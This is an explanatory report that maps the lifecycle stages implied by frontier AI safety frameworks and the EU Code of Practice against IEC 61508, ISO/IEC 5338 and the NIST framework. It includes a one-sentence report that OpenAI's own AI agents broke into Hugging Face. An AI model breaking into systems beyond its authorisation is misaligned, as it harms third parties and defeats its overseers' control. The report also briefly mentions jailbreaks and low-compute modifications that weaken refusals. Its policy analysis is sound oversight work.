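# The lifecycles assumed by frontier AI safety frameworks and the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

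## The documents and how a lifecycle is read out of them

A general-purpose AI model is a trained computer program that can handle many unrelated tasks, from summarising a contract to repairing software, and that other companies can build into their own products. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini are examples. The developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, have published policies on how they will look for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. These policies are called frontier safety frameworks or scaling policies. The European Union has a code of practice with much the same purpose. Each of these documents ties duties to certain moments in a model's life, such as a point in training or the weeks before release. None sets out the whole lifecycle, so readers must infer from the duties what has to happen when.

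### How a developer makes a model

The first large step is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast body of data. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. It produces the model's weights, or parameters, a very long list of numbers that holds everything the model has learned. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights therefore has the model. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. This shapes the model's behaviour and also improves its skills. Developers then test the model, release it through an app or a paid interface (some publish the weights for anyone to download), and keep changing it after release.

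In practice the steps overlap. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes how more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, tested GPT-4o for several months before its launch. They worked with snapshots from different stages of training, with varying safety measures in place. Developers also use models internally before releasing them to the public. It has also become harder to tell where one model ends and the next begins. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A duty triggered by a new model therefore needs a rule for deciding when a model counts as new.

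### Thresholds and safeguards

A frontier safety framework is built on a developer's promise that, if a model proves able to do a certain harmful thing, the developer will have certain protections in place before going further.

The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger protections are required. Developers derive thresholds from threat models, which are detailed accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm. The evaluation organisation METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found three threats most often in such policies: help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. Under OpenAI's thresholds for biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches "High" when it can give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.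 One way to reach "Critical" is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Developers run evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. Several commit to drawing out its full ability in these tests, because weaker testing makes a model look safer than it is.

There are two broad kinds of protection. One limits what users can get out of the model. Anthropic's plans from October 2024, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), included access controls based on the type of user, classifiers that screen questions and answers as they pass, slower monitoring after the fact, and procedures for patching jailbreaks (tricks that get round the other safeguards). The other kind protects the weights from theft, for example by requiring more than one person to authorise access to them.

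On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI judged that, with suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction. The designation required stronger safeguards.

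### The four documents and their force

Three companies' frameworks and one European code make up the comparison. OpenAI's entry consists of two texts, which take up separate rows here.

| Document | First version | Current version | Whom it binds, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic, by its own undertaking |
| Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2, April 2025; revision announced August 2026 | OpenAI, by its own undertaking |
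| Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | May 2026 | OpenAI, which uses it to explain how its practices meet legal requirements |
| Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1, April 2026 | Google DeepMind, by its own undertaking |
| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | July 2025 | July 2025 | Signatories with the most capable models, as an optional way to show compliance with binding law |

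Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, it was the first document of its kind from any company. The current version, 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), is the ninth overall and the fifth in 2026, so citing the policy without a version number is risky. Version 2.0 lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, after Anthropic had overrun the shorter one by three days. Version 2.1 split the threshold for automated AI research in two, and version 3.0 returned to a single threshold, which a model meets if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

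Version 3.0 also changed the nature of the commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The 2026 rewrite replaced that language with Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models, plus internal ones that it judges to pose significant further risk. Because the policy's main written record is published on a schedule, a reader has to work out what stage each model had reached when a report appeared. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, for example, has notes on its coverage of unreleased models and a section on the review before internal use.

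OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023 (OpenAI, 2025), and Version 2 followed in April 2025. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was on the way. In the breach, which happened in July, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No new version appears to have come out since the report, and the Astra decision in September still used the existing thresholds.

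In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second text, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presented as an account of how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53) and the European code. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the two overlap but need not match. The Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and it does not depend on legal compute thresholds, the amounts of training computation that bring a model under a law. Anthropic has made a similar division, with a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties, as Williams and Freund point out. Frameworks are also less voluntary than they were, because Senate Bill 53 obliges large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. A text that a company publishes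 to satisfy the law therefore carries legal weight in California.

Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, and 3.1 was the latest it listed in mid-2026. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 had three sets of them, covering misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Google DeepMind commits to detecting when models reach these levels "throughout the model lifecycle".

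The fourth document is the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), in its final version of 10 July 2025. It gives providers of general-purpose models a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The Act imposes duties on all such providers and adds more for models with systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must prove compliance by other means, and adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. From here on, "the Code" means the Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk.

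The legal duties behind the Code take effect in stages, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, including requests for access to a model and recalls, apply from 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Legal enforcement is the main difference in force between the Code and the company policies. A provider that cannot show compliance with the Act, whether through the Code or otherwise, can face enforcement by the Commission, while a developer that breaks its own voluntary policy risks its reputation.

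### A shared word without a shared definition

Much of the vocabulary these documents share appears in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR counts four more companies that have joined since. The signatories committed to assessing the risks of their frontier models across the AI lifecycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. This wording makes assessment before deployment a firm commitment but leaves earlier assessments to each company's judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first frameworks months before the summit. The commitments turned the practice of a few developers into an expectation for many, and used the word "lifecycle" to describe the period it covers.

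Signatories of the Code make three separate commitments that apply along the "entire model lifecycle", covering safety mitigations, cybersecurity and the tracking of serious incidents. None of the Code's ten commitments defines when that lifecycle begins, though the Commission has named a starting point in separate guidelines. Of the three, only the cybersecurity commitment has a stated end, which comes when the provider publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them.

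### What earlier comparisons counted

METR has made the broadest comparison of company policies, first published in August 2024. The December 2025 edition records which of nine common elements each of twelve policies contains, and sets excerpts from the policies beside passages from the Code and the California law. All twelve policies include safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Eleven cover the security of the weights. Nine define capability thresholds, nine state when or how often evaluations take place, and only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing.

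METR lists nine policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Six developers have both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Naver, Amazon and xAI have conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA have them only for halting development, and Cohere has neither. Half of the twelve policies therefore lack at least one of the two, and a promise to stop may apply at quite different points in the lifecycle.

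METR's table is of limited use here because it records only whether a policy covers each topic. A policy that requires evaluations during training and one that requires them only before release can both count under "evaluation frequency". The table also relies on older versions of the policies, Anthropic's 2.2 and Google DeepMind's 3.0, and it includes Anthropic among the eight because of language that the company has since dropped.

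OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, explicitly lists three stages: research, in which the company trains and tests models in sealed-off environments; internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The post describes OpenAI's practice and is not a new version of either framework, but it is a useful check on any reconstruction, particularly because it treats internal use as a separate stage. The list includes no stage before training or after a model leaves service.

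### From clauses to stages

The documents do not set out a lifecycle, so this report reconstructs one using four questions about each stage: what starts it, what the developer must do there, what decision follows, and what record remains. Each stage then receives one of three grades for each document. A stage is *covered* if the document requires an activity there and a decision follows from it, *mentioned* if the document names the stage or the activity but no decision follows, and *absent* if the document names neither. The grades are interpretations that neither the developers nor the AI Office has endorsed, and some could reasonably be different.

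For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that if a model under development reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the associated risks during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The stage is development, which covers training and everything else before release. The trigger is the finding that the model has reached Critical, and the required activity is putting the safeguards in place. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, overseen by a board committee. It approves or rejects a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders that reviews whether the safeguards suffice. The record consists of a Capabilities Report, on whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, on how well the safeguards work.

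On those answers, development counts as covered, though the answer about the decision is doubtful. OpenAI describes the group's recommendations as concerning the safeguards needed for *deploying* a model, and says that the Safeguards Report guides deployment decisions. A strict reader could conclude that no decision about development itself follows, and grade it "mentioned". METR's reading supports the higher grade, since it places OpenAI among the eight developers with conditions for halting development. But that grade holds only for models at Critical, because the clause does not apply below that level. For a model at High, OpenAI asks for security controls during development and leaves the remaining safeguards until just before deployment.

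Under the Code's fourth commitment, signatories determine whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable and decide on that basis whether to continue developing it, put it on the market or use it. This is a gate, a point past which work may continue only after a stated decision, and it can fall in three different stages. The commitment does not specify when during development it falls. That depends on the trigger points, the events or measured quantities that call for an assessment, which each provider defines and justifies in its own framework. According to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider may set them by elapsed time, training compute, development milestones or changes in who can use the model, among other things. Google DeepMind's phrase about detection throughout the lifecycle covers every stage but by itself ties no decision to any of them, so it would count as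 no more than "mentioned" for any stage.

Some triggers are not events in a particular model's lifecycle. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that quotes the filing, adds that a day earlier the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met that threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the company's trajectory, while the earlier judgement concerns a single model. A duty triggered this way can be assigned to a lifecycle stage only if the developer also says when in a model's development or use it has to act.

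## The phases of IEC 61508, ISO/IEC 5338 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Finding a stage that the companies' frameworks and the Code all leave out requires a list of stages from another source, and three published documents each provide one. IEC 61508 is an engineering standard for the electrical and electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment safe. ISO/IEC 5338 is an international standard on managing an AI system from the first idea to its retirement. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The three come from different fields and divide a product's life differently, so each needs some explanation before it can be used for comparison.

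### IEC 61508: a blade, a cover and sixteen phases

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508 in seven parts. Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010), contains the lifecycle. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. IEC's basic guide to the standard (2004) gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A sensor that cuts the power when the windings get too hot provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it does not respond to an input.

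The guide's longer example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Someone has to lift the cover to clean the blade, and as the cover rises, an electrical circuit switches off the motor and applies a brake. The standard calls the machine the "equipment under control", and the switch, circuit, motor and brake make up the safety-related system. The lifecycle is for the safety-related system. It treats the machine as the source of the hazard, and no phase covers the design of the blade or the decision to build the machine.

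Part 1 numbers its phases from 1 to 16. The names below come from the 2010 edition. The inputs and outputs follow an overview table in IEC's 1997 draft of the first edition, whose phases 9 to 11 were slightly different.

The first three phases identify what could go wrong. In concept (phase 1), engineers learn how the machine works and where it will stand, look for likely sources of harm, and collect the safety regulations that apply. In overall scope definition (2), they set the boundary of the machine and its controls and decide which kinds of event to examine, such as component failures and human mistakes. In hazard and risk analysis (3), they determine, for every mode of operation, which dangerous events are possible, what leads to each, how likely each is and how much harm it could do. The analysis includes reasonably foreseeable misuse and, in the 2010 edition, malicious acts. Each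 phase uses the findings of the one before, and together they produce a description of the hazards and their risks for the later phases. For the blade, the analysis might show that the brake must act before the cover has risen more than 5 mm, and that the blade must stop within a second.

Overall safety requirements (4) turns that description into a specification of what each safety function must do and how reliably. Overall safety requirements allocation (5) assigns the functions to electronic systems and other protective measures, and gives each function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1, the lowest, to 4. How reliable the blade's brake has to be depends on whether a failure would bruise a hand or cut it off, and on whether people lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. IEC settles on SIL 2 in its example. For a function in frequent use, SIL 2 allows one dangerous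 failure every one million to ten million hours, or roughly 114 to 1,140 years of continuous running. The strictest target in Part 1 for a single system in such use is one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

The next three phases are overall operation and maintenance planning (6), overall safety validation planning (7), and overall installation and commissioning planning (8). Each uses the safety requirements to produce a plan. In the standard's diagram, they run alongside the work of building the system. The blade machine's engineers can therefore base the test for the interlock (the switch and circuit that stop the blade) on what it is supposed to do, before the finished interlock's actual behaviour can influence the test.

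Phases 9 to 11 cover the building work. Phase 9, the E/E/PE (electrical, electronic or programmable electronic) system safety requirements specification, sets out in detail what the interlock must do. Phase 10, realisation of the E/E/PE safety-related systems, produces the interlock, and its hardware and software each have a smaller lifecycle, set out in Parts 2 and 3. Phase 11, specification and realisation of other risk reduction measures, covers other kinds of protection, such as a fixed metal guard, whose detailed requirements lie outside the standard. The output passed to later phases is confirmation that each system meets its specification. In the 1997 draft, phase 9 was the building of the electronic system, and two separate phases dealt with other technology and external facilities. The second edition gave the specification its own phase and merged the other two, so the total stayed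 at sixteen, but the same number can refer to different phases in different versions.

Overall installation and commissioning (12) puts the protective system in place, following the plan from phase 8. Overall safety validation (13) then checks the installed system against the requirements from phase 4, following the plan from phase 7. In the blade example, this means lifting the cover, measuring the gap at which the power goes off, and timing how long the blade takes to stop.

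The remaining phases cover the machine's working life and its end. Overall operation, maintenance and repair (14) uses the maintenance plan and must keep the interlock as safe as its designers intended, with a dated record of all work done on it. Overall modification and retrofit (15) starts with a formal request and returns to whichever earlier phase the change affects. For instance, a faster motor would make the blade take longer to stop, which would reopen the hazard analysis. Decommissioning or disposal (16) also starts with a request and requires safety during and after dismantling.

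IEC describes iteration as an essential part of development, even though the phases are numbered in sequence. In its example, an early analysis finds that a safety-related valve can cause harm by failing open or failing closed. The detailed design of the valve's control system later reveals that the valve can also swing back and forth between open and closed. Because this could lead to an accident in a new way, the engineers have to return to phase 3.

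### The checks that run alongside the phases

To keep the lifecycle diagram readable, IEC left out verification, management of functional safety and functional safety assessment, all of which apply to every phase.

Verification means checking whether the output of a phase meets the requirements for that phase, for example by comparing the interlock's wiring diagram with its specification. Validation, phase 13, happens once and covers the complete, installed system. The two words often appear together in AI documents, where the distinction between them is less sharp.

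In a functional safety assessment, people with some independence from the work judge whether the whole arrangement achieves functional safety. The standard has three levels of independence: an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation. The required level rises with the severity of a possible accident or with the safety integrity level, depending on the phase. Assessors may carry out an assessment after each phase or after several, but at least one must take place before the hazard is present. They then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. For the blade machine, someone other than the designer must judge whether it achieves functional safety before the blade can injure anybody. The assessment is the closest thing to a gate in the sixteen phases, although the responsible organisation makes the decision.

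IEC 61508 connects the phases through two requirements. The documentation of each completed phase must contain enough information for later phases and for verification. An organisation responsible for a safety-related system, or for some of its phases, must also appoint one or more people to take charge of those phases and of their interfaces with phases that other organisations carry out. For example, if different companies make the brake and operate the machine, someone must be responsible for the interface between their phases.

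A company that claims to conform to the standard must show that it has met all the relevant requirements. Under the 1997 text, it could use its own lifecycle if it set this out in its safety planning and still met every objective. It could also skip a phase if it justified doing so. This flexibility helps when the standard is used to assess another industry, because meeting the objectives matters more than using the same phase names.

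### The standing of IEC 61508 and its third edition

IEC's publications are recommendations for international use, and IEC leaves certification to independent bodies. However, IEC 61508 is a "basic safety publication", which means that committees writing standards for particular industries should draw on it. Standards based on it include IEC 61511 for process industries, such as chemicals, and ISO 26262 for cars. According to the consultancy Gofore, in *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), no EU directive has IEC 61508 as a harmonised standard. Following it alone therefore doesn't give a manufacturer the presumption of compliance with the corresponding EU law that a harmonised standard would.

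The 2010 edition was still current in mid-November 2026. Voting on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November, and IEC's catalogue entry for it (2026) still listed the text as in development two days later. *Standards Development*, a page from the 61508 Association, an industry group that takes part in the revision, gives early 2027 as the expected date.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will probably keep the same phases. IEC's 2025 committee draft lists the same sixteen and adds a note that a company can demonstrate conformity through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The draft changes more in its treatment of AI. It sorts software that uses AI into technology classes, following ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. Engineers can develop and review Class I software under existing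 functional safety standards. Class II software needs extra methods, and the draft covers it only in combination with another specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III is software for which no adequate set of methods is available yet. The draft does not cover its algorithms, though safety integrity levels may still apply to the hardware that runs them. The final wording may differ from the draft.

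### ISO/IEC 5338: processes first, phases second

Suppose the maker of the blade machine adds a camera and a machine-learning model that stops the blade when a hand comes close. The model learns its behaviour from examples rather than following instructions an engineer wrote, and its performance may get worse as conditions in the factory change. ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), deals with systems of this kind. A joint committee of IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) prepared it.

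ISO/IEC 5338 is organized into 33 processes in four groups. Each process is a kind of work with a purpose, expected outcomes, and activities that produce those outcomes. The standard "does not prescribe a specific life cycle", and the numbering of the processes does not set their order in time. Risk management, for example, can continue from the first meeting until the system is retired.

| Group | Processes |
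|---|---|
| Agreement | Acquisition; supply |
| Organisational project-enabling | Life cycle model management; infrastructure management; portfolio management; human resource management; quality management; knowledge management |
| Technical management | Project planning; project assessment and control; decision management; risk management; configuration management; information management; measurement; quality assurance |
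| Technical | Business or mission analysis; stakeholder needs and requirements definition; system requirements definition; system architecture definition; design definition; system analysis; knowledge acquisition; AI data engineering; implementation; integration; verification; transition; validation; continuous validation; operation; maintenance; disposal |

Thirty of these come from two older standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 for systems and ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 for software, either unchanged or with added guidance for AI. The three that are specific to AI are knowledge acquisition, AI data engineering and continuous validation.

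Knowledge acquisition means collecting what experts know and putting it in a form a computer can use. It matters most for systems that follow rules written by people. AI data engineering covers obtaining and preparing data. For the camera, that would mean many correctly labelled pictures of bare and gloved hands. Continuous validation means testing the model after deployment. If the factory buys gloves in a new colour, the camera's pictures no longer resemble the training data, which is called data drift. If the factory decides that the blade should also stop for tools, the pictures stay the same but the correct answer changes, which is called concept drift.

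ISO/IEC 5338 does include an example of a lifecycle in time order, which it takes from the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989. Both standards call its parts "stages". They are "phases" here, so that "stage" can keep the meaning it has in the reconstruction. There are eight:

1. Inception, in which the organisation weighs needs, requirements and risks and decides whether to build an AI system or a conventional one.
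2. Design and development, which includes preparing the data and training the model.
3. Verification and validation, in which testers check the model before anyone relies on it.
4. Deployment, which moves it into the place where it will work.
5. Operation and monitoring, in which it runs and people watch how well it does.
6. Continuous validation, in which they test it again on fresh data.
7. Re-evaluation, in which they compare its results with its aims and may repeat development and deployment to fix or update it.
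8. Retirement, in which the organisation takes it out of service.

ISO/IEC 22989 limits continuous validation to systems that keep learning during use. ISO/IEC 5338:2023 drops that condition because a model that never changes can still be affected by drift or a technical fault.

The phases can overlap, and work can return to an earlier phase. A software team may develop one feature while customers use another, and developers may redesign a model after it fails a test. The standard retains some order within each piece of work, since developers have to implement a feature before they can test and deploy it. For a machine-learning model, the order is setting requirements, acquiring and preparing data, training, testing, deployment and further tests. Different organisations may own different phases. For example, one company may supply the data, another may train the model and a third may install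 the camera.

ISO/IEC 5338 is less strict than IEC 61508 about decisions to proceed or stop. Its phases "can have entry and exit criteria" that depend on the needs of the system, so gates between phases are optional. Its portfolio management process includes repeated assessments of whether a project still justifies its funding, which is more a commercial question than a safety one. For AI in safety-critical uses, the standard refers readers to ISO/IEC TR 5469.

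To conform to ISO/IEC 5338, a company has to carry out every process, activity and task in it, or justify and document any it leaves out. Like other ISO and IEC standards, the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. It also adds detail to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for an organisation's AI management system.

### The NIST framework: six phases and four functions

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress had directed it to develop one. It is for voluntary use by organisations of any size and in any sector. Its account of the lifecycle is a figure, adapted from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), with six phases:

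1. Plan and design
2. Collect and process data
3. Build and use model
4. Verify and validate
5. Deploy and use
6. Operate and monitor

A companion figure shows who takes part in each phase, with a further column for the people who use the system or are affected by it. It also separates those who build a model from those who verify and validate it, which NIST recommends as best practice. This separation resembles the independence of an assessor under IEC 61508, but NIST sets no minimum grades of independence.

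Most of the framework, however, concerns four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and an organisation's attitude to risk. Under Map, the organisation establishes what a system is for, where people will use it, and whom it could harm. Under Measure, it uses tests and other methods to analyse and track the risks found under Map. Under Manage, it prioritises those risks and acts on them. The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each of which describes an outcome, such as having documented the system's limits, and lets the organisation decide how to achieve it.

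The four NIST functions apply across the lifecycle phases, much as verification and assessment do in IEC 61508. Govern applies throughout, while Map, Measure and Manage recur for as long as the system exists. NIST expects most users to start with Map once Govern is in place, then go on to Measure or Manage. At plan and design, mapping the factory camera would mean asking who works near the blade and what happens if the model misses a gloved hand. If the factory later moves the camera to a different machine, the same questions come up again during operation. Unlike IEC 61508, NIST puts nearly all its content into the functions and very little into the phases.

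The functions also include decisions on whether to continue, though none is tied to a fixed point in the lifecycle. After completing Map, an organisation should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go" decision on designing, developing or deploying the system. In Manage, it determines whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST also advises that where a system poses unacceptable risks, for example because severe harm is already occurring, the organisation should safely stop development and deployment until it can manage those risks.

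The six phases in NIST's figure end with operation, but the framework also covers the end of a system's life. One subcategory under Govern concerns procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely, and one under Manage concerns the means to replace or deactivate a system whose behaviour departs from its intended use.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which groups suggested actions under the same four functions. A year later the White House, in *America's AI Action Plan*, called for revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. None of those subjects is relevant to the lifecycle figure. The phases given here are from version 1.0, so it is worth checking whether NIST has since issued the revision before citing them.

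### Where the three lists part company

IEC 61508 covers the lifecycle of a protective system, such as an interlock, and treats the dangerous machine as that system's surroundings. ISO/IEC 5338 and the NIST framework cover the lifecycle of an AI system, which is the product and may also be the hazard. This difference probably explains why IEC 61508 gives hazard analysis its own phase. Without a hazard there would be no interlock to specify, whereas a company can build a hand-detecting camera without first asking what harm it might do. ISO/IEC 5338 addresses that question in a process and the NIST framework in a function, and either can begin early or late.

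The three documents also place validation at different points. Under IEC 61508, engineers validate the system after installing it, because the interlock's safety depends on how it works on that machine in that factory. The two AI documents place verification and validation before deployment, but both partly return to IEC 61508's order, ISO/IEC 5338 through continuous validation and the NIST framework through monitoring. "Validation" may therefore happen before or after a system enters service.

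Only the NIST list has a separate phase for data. ISO/IEC 5338 has a process for it, and IEC 61508, whose lifecycle was developed in the 1990s for systems that engineers specified and programmed, has no data phase. IEC 61508 is more explicit than the other two about the later stages of the lifecycle, with separate phases for modification and disposal.

Each row of the table groups phases that cover similar work. The matches are approximate. Brackets mark a process or function, listed where a document has no phase for that work.

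| Work | IEC 61508 (2010) | ISO/IEC 5338, with phases from ISO/IEC 22989 | NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the purpose and setting | 1 Concept; 2 Overall scope definition | Inception | Plan and design | IEC starts from equipment that someone else has decided to build |
| Finding hazards and setting safety requirements | 3 Hazard and risk analysis; 4 Overall safety requirements; 5 Overall safety requirements allocation | Inception (risk management process) | Plan and design (Map function) | Only IEC has separate phases for it |
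| Planning the later phases | 6 Operation and maintenance planning; 7 Safety validation planning; 8 Installation and commissioning planning | No phase (project planning process) | Plan and design, in general terms | Only IEC requires a separate plan for each |
| Obtaining and preparing data | No phase | Design and development (AI data engineering process) | Collect and process data | Only NIST has a separate phase for it |
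| Building | 9 E/E/PE system safety requirements specification; 10 Realisation; 11 Other risk reduction measures | Design and development | Build and use model | IEC builds the protection; the others build the AI system |
| Checking before service | 13 Overall safety validation | Verification and validation | Verify and validate | IEC validates after installation, the others before deployment |
| Putting into service | 12 Overall installation and commissioning | Deployment | Deploy and use | NIST's phase also includes use |
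| Running and watching | 14 Overall operation, maintenance and repair | Operation and monitoring; continuous validation | Operate and monitor | ISO/IEC has a separate phase for testing in service |
| Changing | 15 Overall modification and retrofit | Re-evaluation (maintenance process) | No phase (Manage function) | IEC requires a formal request and a return to the phase affected |
| Ending | 16 Decommissioning or disposal | Retirement (disposal process) | No phase (Govern and Manage functions) | NIST covers it outside the lifecycle figure |

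## Before training: where each lifecycle begins

Much of the work on a frontier model happens before pre-training starts. Researchers test designs on small models, engineers collect and clean data, and executives decide how many chips to commit. The Code's lifecycle officially starts after most of this work, at a point the Commission set in separate guidelines. The companies' frameworks give no starting point, so readers have to infer one from the first duty that applies to a particular model.

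### The Commission's definition

Section 2.2 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) defines the lifecycle as beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run". This run uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Everything the provider does to the model afterwards, or pays someone else to do, belongs to the same lifecycle, whether before or after release. The Commission chose a broad definition because developers often make models out of other models, for example by merging the weights of two versions.

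The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so providers have good reason to use the same starting point.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore argue that the lifecycle of a model still in training has not legally begun, although the guidelines call for continuous risk assessment from pre-training onwards.

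The other difficulty is that, on a literal reading, the systemic-risk duties can start after the lifecycle does. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. According to the guidelines, the extra duties for that class apply from the moment a model meets this condition. A 90-day training run that uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a steady pace would cross the threshold on day 15, two weeks after the lifecycle starts on day 1.

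### One model or several

Another firm that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original did.

Suppose Company A trains a base model with one trillion parameters on ten trillion tokens (fragments of text). For some common language models, the guidelines' estimate of compute is six times the parameters times the tokens, which here gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Company A then post-trains the base model into two successors and sells them under new names. An unrelated business, Firm B, modifies the base model for its own product.

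| Model | Developer | Compute added (FLOP) | Share of the base model's compute | Lifecycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Company A | 6 × 10²⁵ | n/a | First lifecycle begins |
| First successor | Company A | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5% | First lifecycle continues |
| Second successor | Company A | 3 × 10²⁵ | 50% | First lifecycle continues |
| Modified model | Firm B | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Second lifecycle begins |

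There are two lifecycles, Company A's and Firm B's. Company A's second successor used half as much compute as the base model, but it does not start a new lifecycle because the one-third rule applies only to outside firms. If Firm B had used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the original compute, it would not have become a provider and there would be only one lifecycle.

If Firm B does not know how much compute Company A used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace the threshold with a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The smaller modification would then make Firm B a provider after all. The guidelines also do not say which total counts if Firm B starts from the second successor, since the Commission regards the successor and the base model as the same model. The successor has used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. If that total counts, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁵, and Firm B's 2.4 × 10²⁵ falls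 below it.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the risk-assessment duties. The Commission's FAQ on the guidelines describes a modifier's obligations as limited to documenting the modification, which is true of the technical documentation but not of these other duties.

Compute is a rough test of whether a modification matters. When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach a third of the original model's training compute, and a firm could probably weaken a model's refusals with far less. The underlying test is still whether the modification significantly changes systemic risk, so the Commission could treat a dangerous modification that uses little compute as an exception.

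The companies use their own criteria for what counts as a new model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires a full capability assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A later version needs another assessment only if it has gained meaningful capabilities that could undermine the earlier case for its safety. Under that rule, Company A's second successor might well need a new assessment, even though EU law treats it as the same model.

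### Notification and the framework deadlines

Article 52 of the AI Act can require action before the lifecycle begins. A provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold or of learning that it will. Companies allocate chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before starting the training run. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the two-week period starts when the provider makes the estimate. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use, including during post-training.

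The notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains the method. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might use 1.04 × 10²⁵ and cross the threshold. Compute is a poor predictor of what a model will be able to do, but a company can estimate it before the model exists.

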